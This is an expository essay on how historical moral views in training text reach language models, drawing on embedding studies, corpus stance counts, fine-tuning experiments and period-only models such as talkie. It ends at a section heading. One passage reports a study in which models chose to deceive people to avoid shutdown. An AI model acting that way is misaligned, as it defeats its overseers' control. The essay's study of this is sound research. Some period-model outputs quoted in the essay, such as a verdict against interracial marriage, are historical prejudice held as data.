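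Even the words of formerly enslaved people served this cause. Norman Yetman, a scholar of the 1930s interviews, says that few slave narratives appeared in the half century after Reconstruction (the postwar rebuilding that ended in 1877), and that almost all of them supported the nostalgic legend of the plantation. That seems too sweeping, since Andrews's list contains as many narratives from after the war as from before it. But the 1930s interviews were certainly easy to use this way. Slate reports that several interviewers belonged to the United Daughters of the Confederacy, and that stories like those they collected, about slaves who loved their masters too much to leave, later circulated in Florida's public schools. In 1998, members of the Sons of Confederate Veterans were still citing the interviews in a North Carolina college course as evidence that 70% of slaves had been satisfied with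 their lives.

For several generations, then, the losers of the war wrote much of its history. From the 1960s, historians used the same interviews and the older narratives to overturn that account. Their books and the lessons, articles and web pages based on them now probably outweigh all the earlier text. No one seems to have measured this, but a rough calculation makes it plausible. If all 204 narratives and the 279 proslavery publications in the review above were as long as the average Harvard volume, about 246,000 tokens, they would total 119 million tokens, though most were shorter. The interviews, at a little over 10,000 pages, would add perhaps 5 million. Modern writing about slavery would exceed that total if it made up just one token in 100,000 of a 14-trillion-token corpus. The calculation leaves out newspapers, which carried much of the original debate.

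### Inferring moral change from word patterns

In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020), Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues used word embeddings to try to recover moral change from old text without reading it for argument. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. They used existing embeddings for each decade from 1800 to 1999. One set came from 850 billion tokens of English in Google Books, and a smaller set came from the Corpus of Historical American English, which is balanced by genre.

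To locate virtue and vice among these lists of numbers, Xie and colleagues used a psychologists' dictionary of words about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and their opposites. They averaged the embeddings of the virtue words and of the vice words, then measured how far a word such as "slavery" was from each average:

p(c | q) = exp(−‖q − m_c‖) / Σₖ exp(−‖q − mₖ‖)

Here q is the embedding of "slavery", m_c is the average for class c, and the bars stand for distance. If "slavery" were 1.0 away from virtue and 1.2 from vice, the model would give virtue a probability of 55%. If the distances were 1.3 and 0.9, the probability would be 40%.

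In books from the early nineteenth century, the word "slavery" was near the border between virtue and vice. It moved towards vice over two centuries, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved towards virtue over the same period.

To check the method, Xie and colleagues removed each dictionary word in turn and had the model classify it. With Google Books embeddings for the 1990s, the model correctly classified 90% of the words as virtue or vice, compared with 50% for guessing, and it averaged 89% over all the decades. Its scores correlated only moderately (0.43) with people's ratings of how pleasant 12,293 words are, which makes sense because words like "dessert" are pleasant but not virtuous. The model's scores also broadly matched a 2013 survey in 40 countries on eight topics, including abortion and homosexuality.

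None of these checks compares the slavery curve with what people thought in 1860, because nobody polled them. The embedding for "slavery" combines every use of the word, whether the writer was defending slavery, condemning it or complaining of slavery to drink. The drop in the 1860s could mean that authors changed their minds, that defenders of slavery stopped publishing, or that they kept writing but used other words, as many had earlier with "servitude" and "our domestic institutions". The curve is good evidence that the words around "slavery" in printed books changed, but weaker evidence of what the public thought.

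Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026), in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, started from experiments in which people say what a word brings to mind. For a word with T responses, of which M are moral terms, P of them positive and N negative, they defined

moral relevance = M / T

moral polarity = (P − N) / (2T) + ½

If "smoking" drew 100 responses, with 5 positive moral terms and 25 negative ones, its relevance would be 0.30 and its polarity 0.40.

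Nobody ran such experiments in 1850, so Ramezani and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the modern scores from COHA's text for the 2000s. The network used information about which words occur next to each other and how BERT, an earlier language model, represents them. They then applied it to each decade back to the 1850s, covering more than 20,000 concepts. On modern words held back from training, its predictions correlated with the real scores at about 0.67 for both measures, explaining around 45% of the variation. For past decades, it rated diseases and political leaders as more morally charged than random words, as expected.

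Their analysis of wars comes closest to a statistical test of the saying that history is written by the winners. Across 210 comparisons, the losing side scored as more morally relevant and more morally negative than the winning side, but the effects were small. A model that guessed the winner from the moral scores and general sentiment was right 59% of the time, against 50% for chance. COHA is an American corpus, and in wars such as the Second World War the losers were America's enemies. Because the scores cover whole decades, they can't separate hostility during the fighting from judgments made after defeat.

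Ramezani and colleagues mention slavery only as an example of something people came to condemn too long ago for laboratory study, and they plot no curve for it. They acknowledge that editorial policies and genre affect the record, and that their corpora reflect English speakers in the United States. Older text adds another uncertainty. The network learned from present-day associations and BERT from mostly modern text, so together they may interpret an 1850s sentence partly in a modern sense.

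### Counting advocacy in open corpora

Neither method counts how many documents argue for a view. The closest published count concerns present-day politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled about a million English documents from four open pretraining corpora, including The Pile. They had language models pick out the documents with a political leaning, an average of 5.4%, and decide whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter immigration rules. They summarised each policy as

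net stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In the invented count above, the net stance would go from +0.33 in the 1850s to −0.20 in the 1900s and −0.95 in the 2000s. Documents that only describe or quote the view drop out of the formula, so the result would be the same with 600 of them or none.

On every policy, the net stance had the same direction in all four corpora, though its size varied. The labels were reasonably good but contained errors. Two people independently labelled 200 documents, and their agreement averaged 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measured against the human labels, the automatic labels averaged 77% precision (the share of labels that were right) and 88% recall (the share of real cases found).

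No one seems to have published a similar count for slavery, eugenics, Prohibition or women's suffrage in an open pretraining corpus. Counting defences of slavery would be harder than counting support for current policies, because modern advocacy for slavery is so rare. If one in a hundred documents about slavery defended it, and a classifier found 88% of those but mislabelled 2% of the rest, it would correctly flag 88 of every 10,000 documents and wrongly flag 198. More than two-thirds of the apparent defences would be mislabelled. Many of these would probably be documents in which historians and abolitionists quote the people they opposed. Someone would have to read the flagged documents before trusting the count.

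## How training turns the mix of texts into moral answers

Suppose someone did make such a count and found that 10% of a corpus's text on some moral question was old, and that most of that old text defended a view few people hold now. How often a base model gave that view would still depend heavily on the prompt, because a document's wording is good evidence of when its author lived.

### A mixture of eras

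An idealised base model behaves as if it first worked out which era a prompt came from and then answered as writers of that era would:

p(answer | prompt) = Σₑ p(e | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, e)

Here e stands for an era. The first factor is the probability that a document with this opening comes from era e, and the second is how often documents from that era continue with the given answer.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe human dialogue with a formula of the same form, but with the speaker's hidden state, such as emotions, beliefs and goals, in place of eras. They expect a base model to match the human mixture only in an ideal limit, where the data is representative and training has fully converged. The formula describes the answers that perfect training would produce. Real corpora are not representative,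 and a real model has no list of eras and never computes this sum.

In an invented example with two eras, the question is whether a husband may open his wife's letters. The answer is "acceptable" with probability 0.8 in period text and 0.01 in modern text. A modern-sounding prompt gives period text a weight of 0.02, so the chance of "acceptable" is 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2.6%. With the same model and corpus, an archaic prompt raises that weight to 0.7 and the chance to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 56%. The 2.6% is close to a default answer, since most prompts that name no era still sound modern, while the 56% depends on how easily a prompt can recover the old view.

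The weights depend on how much of the corpus is period text and on how the prompt is worded. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a prompt comes from period text equal the ratio of period to modern text in the corpus, multiplied by how much more common the prompt's wording is in period text. If a tenth of the corpus is period text, the starting odds are 1 to 9. Archaic wording that is 21 times as common in period text raises them to 21 to 9, which gives the weight of 0.7 (21/30).

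Doubling the amount of period text would raise the chance of the answer "acceptable" from 2.6% to 4.1% for the modern prompt and from 56% to 66% for the archaic one. Survival, scanning and filtering therefore affect the answers, but in this example rewording the prompt affects them far more.

Era is also a crude category, because text from the 1850s includes writing by both planters and abolitionists. The 0.8 is therefore an average over people who disagreed, and a prompt in one side's voice would shift it. An archaic prompt might also open a modern historical novel whose author wants the reader to find the husband cruel.

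### Sampling and the likeliest answer

If a program samples answers according to the model's probabilities, the modern prompt above yields "acceptable" about 26 times in 1,000. If it always picks the most likely answer, the modern prompt never yields "acceptable" and the archaic prompt always does. Under this second method, the answer changes to "acceptable" when the weight on period text passes 0.62.

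Many programs use a setting between these two, called temperature (T). They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale them to add up to one. With one-word answers and a T of 0.7, a common choice, the 2.6% shrinks to about 0.6%. A researcher who collects a few answers at this setting could easily conclude that a model has lost a view when it still gives that view some probability.

Training can exaggerate a majority view in the probabilities a model assigns to answers, before any answer is chosen. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models (trained them further on a small, specialised set of text) on survey questions where the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They mixed the two groups' answers in eleven proportions, from all one group's to all the other's.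 On questions that the training covered, the models gave the larger group's answers more often than that group's share of the examples would justify. This was also true when the researchers used the full answer probabilities instead of only the likeliest answers.

On other questions, the models' lean followed the mix as long as each group supplied at least 30% of the examples, and levelled off beyond that point. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The training data were small sets of multiple-choice answers, very different from trillions of tokens of books and web pages. But one of the methods Liu and colleagues used trains a model to predict text, as pretraining does, so the results give some reason to doubt that a minority view always keeps its share.

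### Views too rare to learn

The mixture formula also assumes that a model has learned how each era answers, but a model may not learn rare material at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with short biographies of invented people, then tested whether models could complete facts such as birthplaces. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of these facts when biographies made up 25% of the mix or less, and improved steadily only above 30%. At 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

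Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model lowers its total loss most by using its capacity on whatever improves prediction most, and when the biographies fall below a certain share of the training text, that is other text. Larger models can learn the biographies from a smaller share, and current models have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as these small ones. Invented biographies are also unusually hard to learn because nothing else in the corpus helps to predict them, whereas a defence of serfdom shares its scripture, economics and vocabulary with many other books.

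Those percentages therefore do not apply to moral views, but the same mechanism could still affect them. A model with little text from an era might learn its spelling and sentence rhythm, which recur on every page, but fill in its arguments from modern accounts. Gu and colleagues found that randomly discarding some of the rare material helped small models learn more of it, because each remaining fact appeared more often. Doing this with old pamphlets would mean that the model learned a few authors better but learned nothing from the ones discarded.

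### Do models follow their corpora on politics?

Besides counting political documents, Ceron and colleagues compared corpora with the models trained on them. They chose three model families whose training data do not overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which was trained on The Pile. They sampled each corpus in a single pass, giving every document the same chance of selection. They set the sample size at 500,000 documents for Olmo's main corpus and 200,000 for each of the other pretraining corpora, leaving out the collections of code and mathematics.

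Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones in the pretraining corpora, and about 6.3 times as common in the data for the first stage of Olmo's post-training. The true ratios may be higher, because when the two language models that sorted the documents were tested on news articles labelled by people, they identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

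To measure the models' stances, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one supporting free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement in 72 forms and sampled 30 answers to each. They then compared the models' average stances on eight policies with the net stance of the documents.

| Model | Training data | Correlation | Confidence interval |
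|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Main pretraining corpus | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Later pretraining corpus | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, first post-training stage | Example replies | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, second post-training stage | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, final assistant | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | Web crawl | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
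| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation of 0.88 is high, but each correlation is based on only eight data points, and five of the seven rows come from one model family. Pythia's result was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers.

Ceron and colleagues say their results show an association, not a cause. The corpora's stances also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never trained on almost as well as its own. All eight policies have plenty of modern advocates on both sides, so the results don't show what happens to a view that has a large nineteenth-century literature and hardly any defenders since.

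### Changing the corpus on purpose

An experiment can test causation by training otherwise identical models on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models of 6.9 billion parameters and varying the text about how AI systems behave. They tested the models on scenarios with two actions, one tempting but harmful, such as deceiving people to avoid being shut down. A base model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time when the prompt described it as an AI assistant. The rate was 9% for a model whose training text included synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well.

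The improvement extended to questions for which the researchers had written no documents, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Adding documents in which AI systems behaved badly had a much smaller effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the first set of questions and leaving it unchanged on the second.

The added documents made up 1% of the text but changed the answers by 36 percentage points. They could have this effect because a model does not simply average its whole corpus, and they were a much larger share of the text about such scenarios. Tice and colleagues had generated about 2,800 of them for each question in the first set. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training produced most of the benefit, but neither the selection chain nor the mixture formula takes the order of training into account. The experiment shows that a small amount of focused text can change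 a base model's default, but it did not measure this effect for historical moral views.

### Fine-tuning on novels from each decade

Training a model from scratch on old text alone is expensive, so some researchers fine-tune an existing model on period text instead. For *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019 (the BookPAGE corpus). They fine-tuned a separate copy of each of three models for each decade, using that decade's novels. They then had each copy complete each of a set of sentences 50 times, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is".

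The copies of Llama 3 made the CEO a woman in 8% of completions after training on novels from the 1950s and in 22% after training on novels from the 2010s. This is a rise from four to eleven completions out of only 50, and the changes between neighbouring decades are smaller still. The share of completions with a Black mathematician fell from 28% to 6% over the same period, so not every trend ran towards equality. Models from three companies gave similar answers after fine-tuning, which suggests that the novels had a strong influence. All three, for example, made a nurse a woman about 70% of the time.

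These results show that text from a decade can move a model towards that decade's associations. They don't measure how strong those associations already were in a base model, because the novels themselves supplied the associations, and the Llama and Mixtral versions had already gone through post-training.

Madhusudan and colleagues report that the role of CEO does not appear in their 1950s novels. They see it as an advantage that their method can still give an answer, which older methods based on word embeddings can't. But the "1950s" answer must combine patterns from the novels with knowledge of CEOs that the model gained elsewhere, probably from much later text.

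Novels also contain villains and eccentrics. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on stories about people can pass the characters' traits to an AI assistant, so a model fine-tuned on novels may reflect their characters more than their authors or readers.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) fine-tuned a small version of GPT-4o on about 2,000 passages from 1905–1914 to test how convincing its period writing would be. A program trained to date prose gave the model's output nearly the same spread of dates as real books.

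People were harder to fool in a second test, for which the researchers chose passages on subjects that are now understood differently, such as beri-beri, a vitamin deficiency that writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. Expert readers had to pick the real passage from a set that also included three written by models. They chose correctly 56% of the time and picked the fine-tuned model's passage 30% of the time, while guessing would have selected each passage 25% of the time. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that models may need pretraining on period prose to simulate historical perspectives reliably.

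### Nineteenth-century bird names

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model on nineteenth-century names for birds, which have no obvious moral content. Marks and colleagues recount that the model then behaved as if it belonged to that century in other ways too, for instance by stating that the United States has 38 states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. They explain that old bird names are evidence about what sort of character is speaking, so training on them makes the assistant more likely to be a nineteenth-century person. In the mixture formula, the fine-tuning raised the weight on the nineteenth century without adding any text about the era's other beliefs.

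The result is good evidence that a modern model has a connected picture of the period and that post-training does not erase it. It is weaker evidence about moral views, because a model could learn the number of states from any recent history website, and its idea of a Victorian's opinions might come from similar sources. The experiment also doesn't measure how much weight an unaltered base model gives to the nineteenth century.

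*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found a similar spread among political opinions after models were fine-tuned on harmless-looking text about a narrow range of topics. A model trained on right-leaning economics attributed racial disparities mainly to skills and preferences, not discrimination. Its left-leaning counterpart, when asked for the best case for violent revolution, argued that redistributing power typically requires violence or a credible threat of it.

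Certain opinions evidently tend to occur together, so a prompt with one period opinion might bring out others. But which opinions occur together has changed over time. Many nineteenth-century temperance campaigners also worked for women's suffrage, and a model trained mainly on recent text might instead give such a campaigner the views of a present-day social conservative.

### What survives post-training

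*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) hypothesizes that an assistant is a patchwork of many speakers in the pretraining corpus and inherits its values from them. If so, old views could reach an assistant even if no developer chose them. But the evidence on how much of a base model's outlook survives in the assistant is mixed.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed base models through post-training with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. The first stage, training on example replies, changed the models' stances early and strongly. Training a Llama model on real conversations with an older chatbot raised its average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, with the peak reached within roughly the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on synthetic instructions instead made it more supportive of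 immigration and hardly more neutral.

Later preference training usually changed less, because the preferred and rejected replies tended to express similar stances. However, support on climate change rose by 20 and 27 points under two of the three methods. Preference training could also reshape a model's values when Bhatia and colleagues gave the two replies conflicting stances.

Ceron and colleagues found more continuity. Olmo's stances on the eight policies kept the same direction from the base model to the finished assistant. But its post-training data leaned the same way as its pretraining corpus, and more strongly, so it is impossible to tell whether the stances survived from pretraining or were taught again.

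Tice and colleagues avoided that difficulty by giving all their models identical post-training. The effects of pretraining persisted: with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good AI behaviour chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, the model pretrained on extra bad behaviour was worse than the ordinary model before post-training and better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. If moral views work the same way, a corpus with many defences of slavery would not necessarily produce an assistant more inclined to defend slavery.

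The training method also affects which leanings survive. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama to have political leanings of different strengths, then tried to remove them. A second round of training on example answers, split about equally between the two parties, removed even extreme leanings. A common form of preference training on balanced data left them almost unchanged. Leanings that come from pretraining rather than fine-tuning may be harder or easier to remove.

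Post-training also seems to narrow the range of people a model can imitate. Kang and colleagues argue that an assistant's personality no longer depends much on context, because developers want one consistent voice. If so, an archaic prompt would change an assistant's answers less than a base model's.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They tested how well models predicted the responses of 208,021 people in psychology experiments. Base models did better than post-trained versions in almost every comparison, and not only because post-trained models are more predictable. The difference was small but grew from 0.02 standard deviations in one generation of the Qwen models to 0.16 three generations later. The participants were modern people doing tasks such as deciding whether "bunkpunk"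 is an English word, so the study doesn't directly measure the loss of opinions from earlier periods.

Base models can also have more of a moral outlook than their answers suggest. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, asked base and chat models to judge claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". One small Llama base model agreed with human judgments only slightly more often than chance, and its chat version did about eight points better. The researchers then searched for a consistent set of true-or-false labels in which the base model could best predict each label from the others. These labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for all four models tested, more often than the chat versions' answers did.

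The human judgments came from present-day crowdworkers, so the most coherent set of verdicts in these base models was already modern before any post-training. A nineteenth-century set might be recoverable from the same models, but this method returns only one set of labels, and nobody ran it with prompts set in an earlier period.

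## What models trained only on old text say

Training a model only on old text is one way to find out what that text teaches it. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed using such models in psychology experiments in place of people who are no longer alive. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes their hope that answers from "these faux individuals can reflect the psychology of past societies".

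Varnum explained the reasoning in an interview with Scientific American. Researchers had already used ChatGPT to simulate present-day participants in 70 large survey experiments, and the results correlated at about 0.9 with the originals. A model trained on old writing might simulate people from an earlier society in the same way. But researchers could compute that correlation only because real people had taken the surveys. Nobody can survey the readers of 1850, so there is usually nothing to check a period-only model against.

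### Why take the modern text out

In the invented example of the husband who opens his wife's letters, a modern-sounding prompt got the answer "acceptable" only 2.6% of the time. A model trained only on period text would give that answer to the same prompt 80% of the time, which is the period average. Its training text would also exclude later descriptions of such husbands by historians and novelists, so it couldn't have learned about them second-hand.

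Prompting a modern model is a poor substitute for training one only on old text. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove a model's knowledge of later events, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget the Second World War. Underwood and colleagues found that even showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make its output consistent with period style.

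Kocur used Polish spelling to measure the problem. Many Polish words that now end in *-cja* often ended in *-cya* before 1918. Two modern Polish models used the newer form about 97% of the time, even under a heading for a 1905 newspaper in the old spelling. After Kocur showed them four real passages that used only the old form, one model still wrote the new form 45% of the time and the other 77%, compared with 3% for Kocur's largest period-only model. The modern models were small, with 1.6 billion parameters at most, so a current commercial model would probably do better. It may still have more trouble with a period's moral assumptions, because most of them are not visible in example passages the way spelling is.

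### Five models and the text behind them

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released the largest of these models, talkie, in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, and Göttlich and colleagues trained Ranke-4B, a family of models named after the nineteenth-century historian Leopold von Ranke. The table also lists Kocur's Wieszcz-XIX and the classical Chinese Lüshi-1840.

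| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Training text | Main sources | Known or suspected later text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | English books, newspapers, journals, patents, case law | Facts about Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | English books, nearly all from Harvard's library | Library stamps, editors' notes, misdated serials |
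| Ranke-4B | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | A larger collection of dated text | Misdated documents suspected |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 1918 | 47, 107 or 349 million | 6.75 billion tokens | Polish periodicals | 0.04–0.38% of the text |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters | Official histories, commentaries, Buddhist and Daoist canons | At least four books, later prefaces and modern notes |

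The models differ so much in size that their answers are not equally reliable. A story from Kocur's 107-million-parameter model became incoherent within four lines, while the 349-million-parameter one could write a coherent scene. If a model as small as the first gives contradictory moral verdicts, the reason may be its size rather than disagreement among its sources.

Scanning errors also reduce how much these models learn from their training text. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on pre-1931 texts transcribed by conventional OCR software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. A view that appears mainly in badly printed newspapers could therefore be common in talkie's corpus but have little effect on its answers.

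To show how much the age of the text matters, Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of talkie with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on modern web pages. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The twin is also the best available comparison for talkie's moral answers because the two models have the same size and design, but differences in their answers could still come from the text's age, its genre or the quality of its scans.

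### How later text gets in

A period-only model can learn about later events from a misdated book or from a modern introduction to an old one. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's corpus with a program that searched for anachronistic phrases, but the model still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of the laws he signed. It had also learned some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues used rules to remove library stamps, web addresses and editorial credits, but warn that complete removal is difficult. Göttlich wrote on the forum Hacker News (2025) that the Ranke-4B team discards documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when several are possible.

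Researchers test for leaks by measuring how much descriptions of later events surprise a model. Luo and colleagues calculate

bits per byte = −Σ ln p(token) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token of the description. In plain English text a byte is one character. If a model gives a 60-character description a total probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, the score is 1.0, and if it gives 2⁻⁹⁰, the score is 1.5. On 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, the scores of the period-only models rose after their cutoffs, while those of a modern Llama model stayed comparatively flat. Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

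*Lüshi-1840* shows the limits of such tests. It tested its model on Chinese chronicles compiled after the model's cutoff, and divided the model's prediction error on each passage by that of a modern model. The ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. But the rise began before 1840, because the court chronicles in the training text end in 1820. Adding the later court records and some other late books to the training text of a smaller version of the model cut the figure from 1.33 to 1.16, though they added only 2.7% more text. The test therefore measures how well a corpus covers each decade, and puts the model's real cutoff nearer to 1820. It also missed the twentieth-century notes and other late material that an audit of the corpus had already found.

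A small amount of later text leaking into the training data probably matters less for moral questions than for tests of forecasting. One article is enough to teach a model who won an election, but a moral judgment repeated across thousands of old books should be harder to overturn. This isn't guaranteed, because Tice and colleagues found that a small amount of focused text can change a model's default.

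When Kocur's model lacks the later meaning of a term, it can give a fluent answer about something else. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, it gave 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently taking the union for a dynastic one. Such a model may misinterpret a moral question phrased in modern terms in the same way.

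### The year on the label

A model trained on text up to 1930 reflects an earlier period, because most of its text is older. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, written by an academic who tested talkie before its release, describes a test in which 100 copies of the model were asked what year it was. The median answer was around 1860. In one reply, the model said the American president was James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, and predicted that Abraham Lincoln would succeed him.

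The same problem affects the other models. TypewriterLM's text ends in 1913 but is concentrated between 1800 and 1900. The Ranke-4B project invited readers to "imagine you could interview thousands of educated individuals from 1913", and a Hacker News reader objected that text up to 1913 could include anything back to Homer. The problem matters most for questions on which opinion was changing. A corpus that ends in 1930, for example, contains one decade of writing from after American women won the vote nationally and many decades from before.

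Prompts can change which period talkie imitates, within the range its training text covers. According to Res Obscura, a request in a modern tone produced a poem in the style of the 1920s, while eighteenth-century wording produced an older rhyme scheme. Attempts to reach much earlier periods failed, probably because the corpus contains little text from them. So even a model trained only on old text blends several generations in its default answers, and some generations are easier to recover than others.

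### How the chat versions learned to converse

The public mostly uses talkie as a chatbot, which has been through post-training. Levine and colleagues wanted to avoid modern examples of chat, so they first extracted requests and replies from old etiquette manuals (including *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette*, from 1859), letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate talkie's replies, and trained talkie toward the higher-rated ones. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

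Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback from a modern judge makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After such feedback, an earlier version answered in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. The judge scored how well replies followed instructions, but it could also have given higher scores to replies that expressed some moral attitudes, though no one seems to have tested this.

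Res Obscura suggests that the old manuals pulled the chatbot toward "the late Victorian parlor", even though the base model contains plenty of information about the 1920s. The median answer of 1860 may therefore partly reflect post-training. Res Obscura proposes training the same base model on the testimony of accused criminals at the Old Bailey instead, which would probably teach it a quite different standard for a sensible answer.

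Luo and colleagues used a stricter method for TypewriterLM. Each reply could contain only words from a particular pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A thousand such replies made up the first training set. But Claude Opus wrote the matching questions, and a language model helped choose which replies to keep. Modern models therefore influenced which old sentences TypewriterLM learned from, though they added almost no words of their own to the replies.

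### Twelve moral questions

Yakura and colleagues put the same twelve moral questions to talkie and to GPT-5.5, a mainstream OpenAI model. They began with about 420 survey wordings. Some had been collected for an earlier study of whether people think morality is declining, and others were Gallup questions first asked between 1935 and 1969. They added 44 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant items begin in 1972, taking from each subject the question on which opinion had changed most.

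The researchers then dropped questions that depended on later events or asked for a fact, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer. Two of the researchers rated the other questions for moral content and for whether they would have made sense before 1930. Forty-one questions remained, and the researchers used twelve of these, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. The final set covered contraception, abortion, euthanasia, capital punishment, hitting children, premarital sex, same-sex relations, interracial marriage, married women's paid work, women in high office, police permits for guns and the employment of openly gay teachers.

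The researchers turned each question into a sentence that stopped just before the verdict, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is". Small changes in wording affected the completions. Talkie completed "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as a sentence about childbirth until the researchers added the word "deliberately". When a sentence about public relief began with the amount of money spent, the model described the amount as large and gave no moral verdict.

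For each sentence, Yakura and colleagues drew 25 completions at a temperature of 1. They chose one to represent the model, preferring the side it took most often. Talkie called the death penalty for murder "justifiable" because murder was "a crime so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished". It called interracial marriage "unsuccessful" on the grounds that racial differences were hostile to harmony.

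Twenty-five draws are enough to identify a model's more common verdict when it leans strongly to one side. A verdict it gives 80% of the time will almost always be the majority, but one it gives 60% of the time will end up in the minority in about 15% of such experiments. Yakura and colleagues report that the verdicts on euthanasia and on hitting children were divided, so a single representative answer leaves out some of what the model learned.

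Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. Yakura and colleagues describe the set as a sample of contested positions, and the General Social Survey questions were included because opinion on them had moved. The share of disagreements therefore doesn't measure how much moral opinion as a whole has changed since 1930. Questions about lying to a friend or robbing a neighbour would probably have produced more agreement.

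GPT-5.5 also commented on the question instead of answering it in 94 of 300 initial draws, so the researchers restricted its first reply to two options. The age of the text alone can't explain the disagreement, because GPT-5.5 is far more capable and has had extensive post-training of its own. Yakura and colleagues recommend a comparison with talkie's web-trained twin, which would remove much of this difficulty.

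Talkie matched five of the eight old Gallup polls, which is weak evidence either way because coin tosses would match at least five about 36% of the time. Without abortion, where the poll asked about a specific case and the test sentence was general, talkie matched five of seven, and coin tosses would do at least that well 23% of the time. Gallup began polling in 1935, after talkie's text ends, so a model trained on a lot of Victorian writing is being compared with the opinions of people who had lived through the Depression and, in some cases, the Second World War.

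It is also unclear which version of talkie gave the answers. One appendix describes the system participants used as instruction-tuned, meaning it had been through post-training. Another says the historical model "has no instruction tuning and cannot be instructed", and describes it copying the words of an instruction into its completions, as a base model might. Perhaps the researchers used the base model for the fixed answers and the chatbot for live conversation, but the paper does not say so. If the answers came from the chatbot, they partly reflect etiquette manuals and Claude's ratings, and are weaker evidence of what pretraining alone passed on.

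In an experiment using the twelve questions, 240 people each talked to one of the two models and predicted its verdicts. Those who talked to talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while those who talked to GPT-5.5 lowered it only from 5.54 to 5.39.

### Prejudice under neutral prompts

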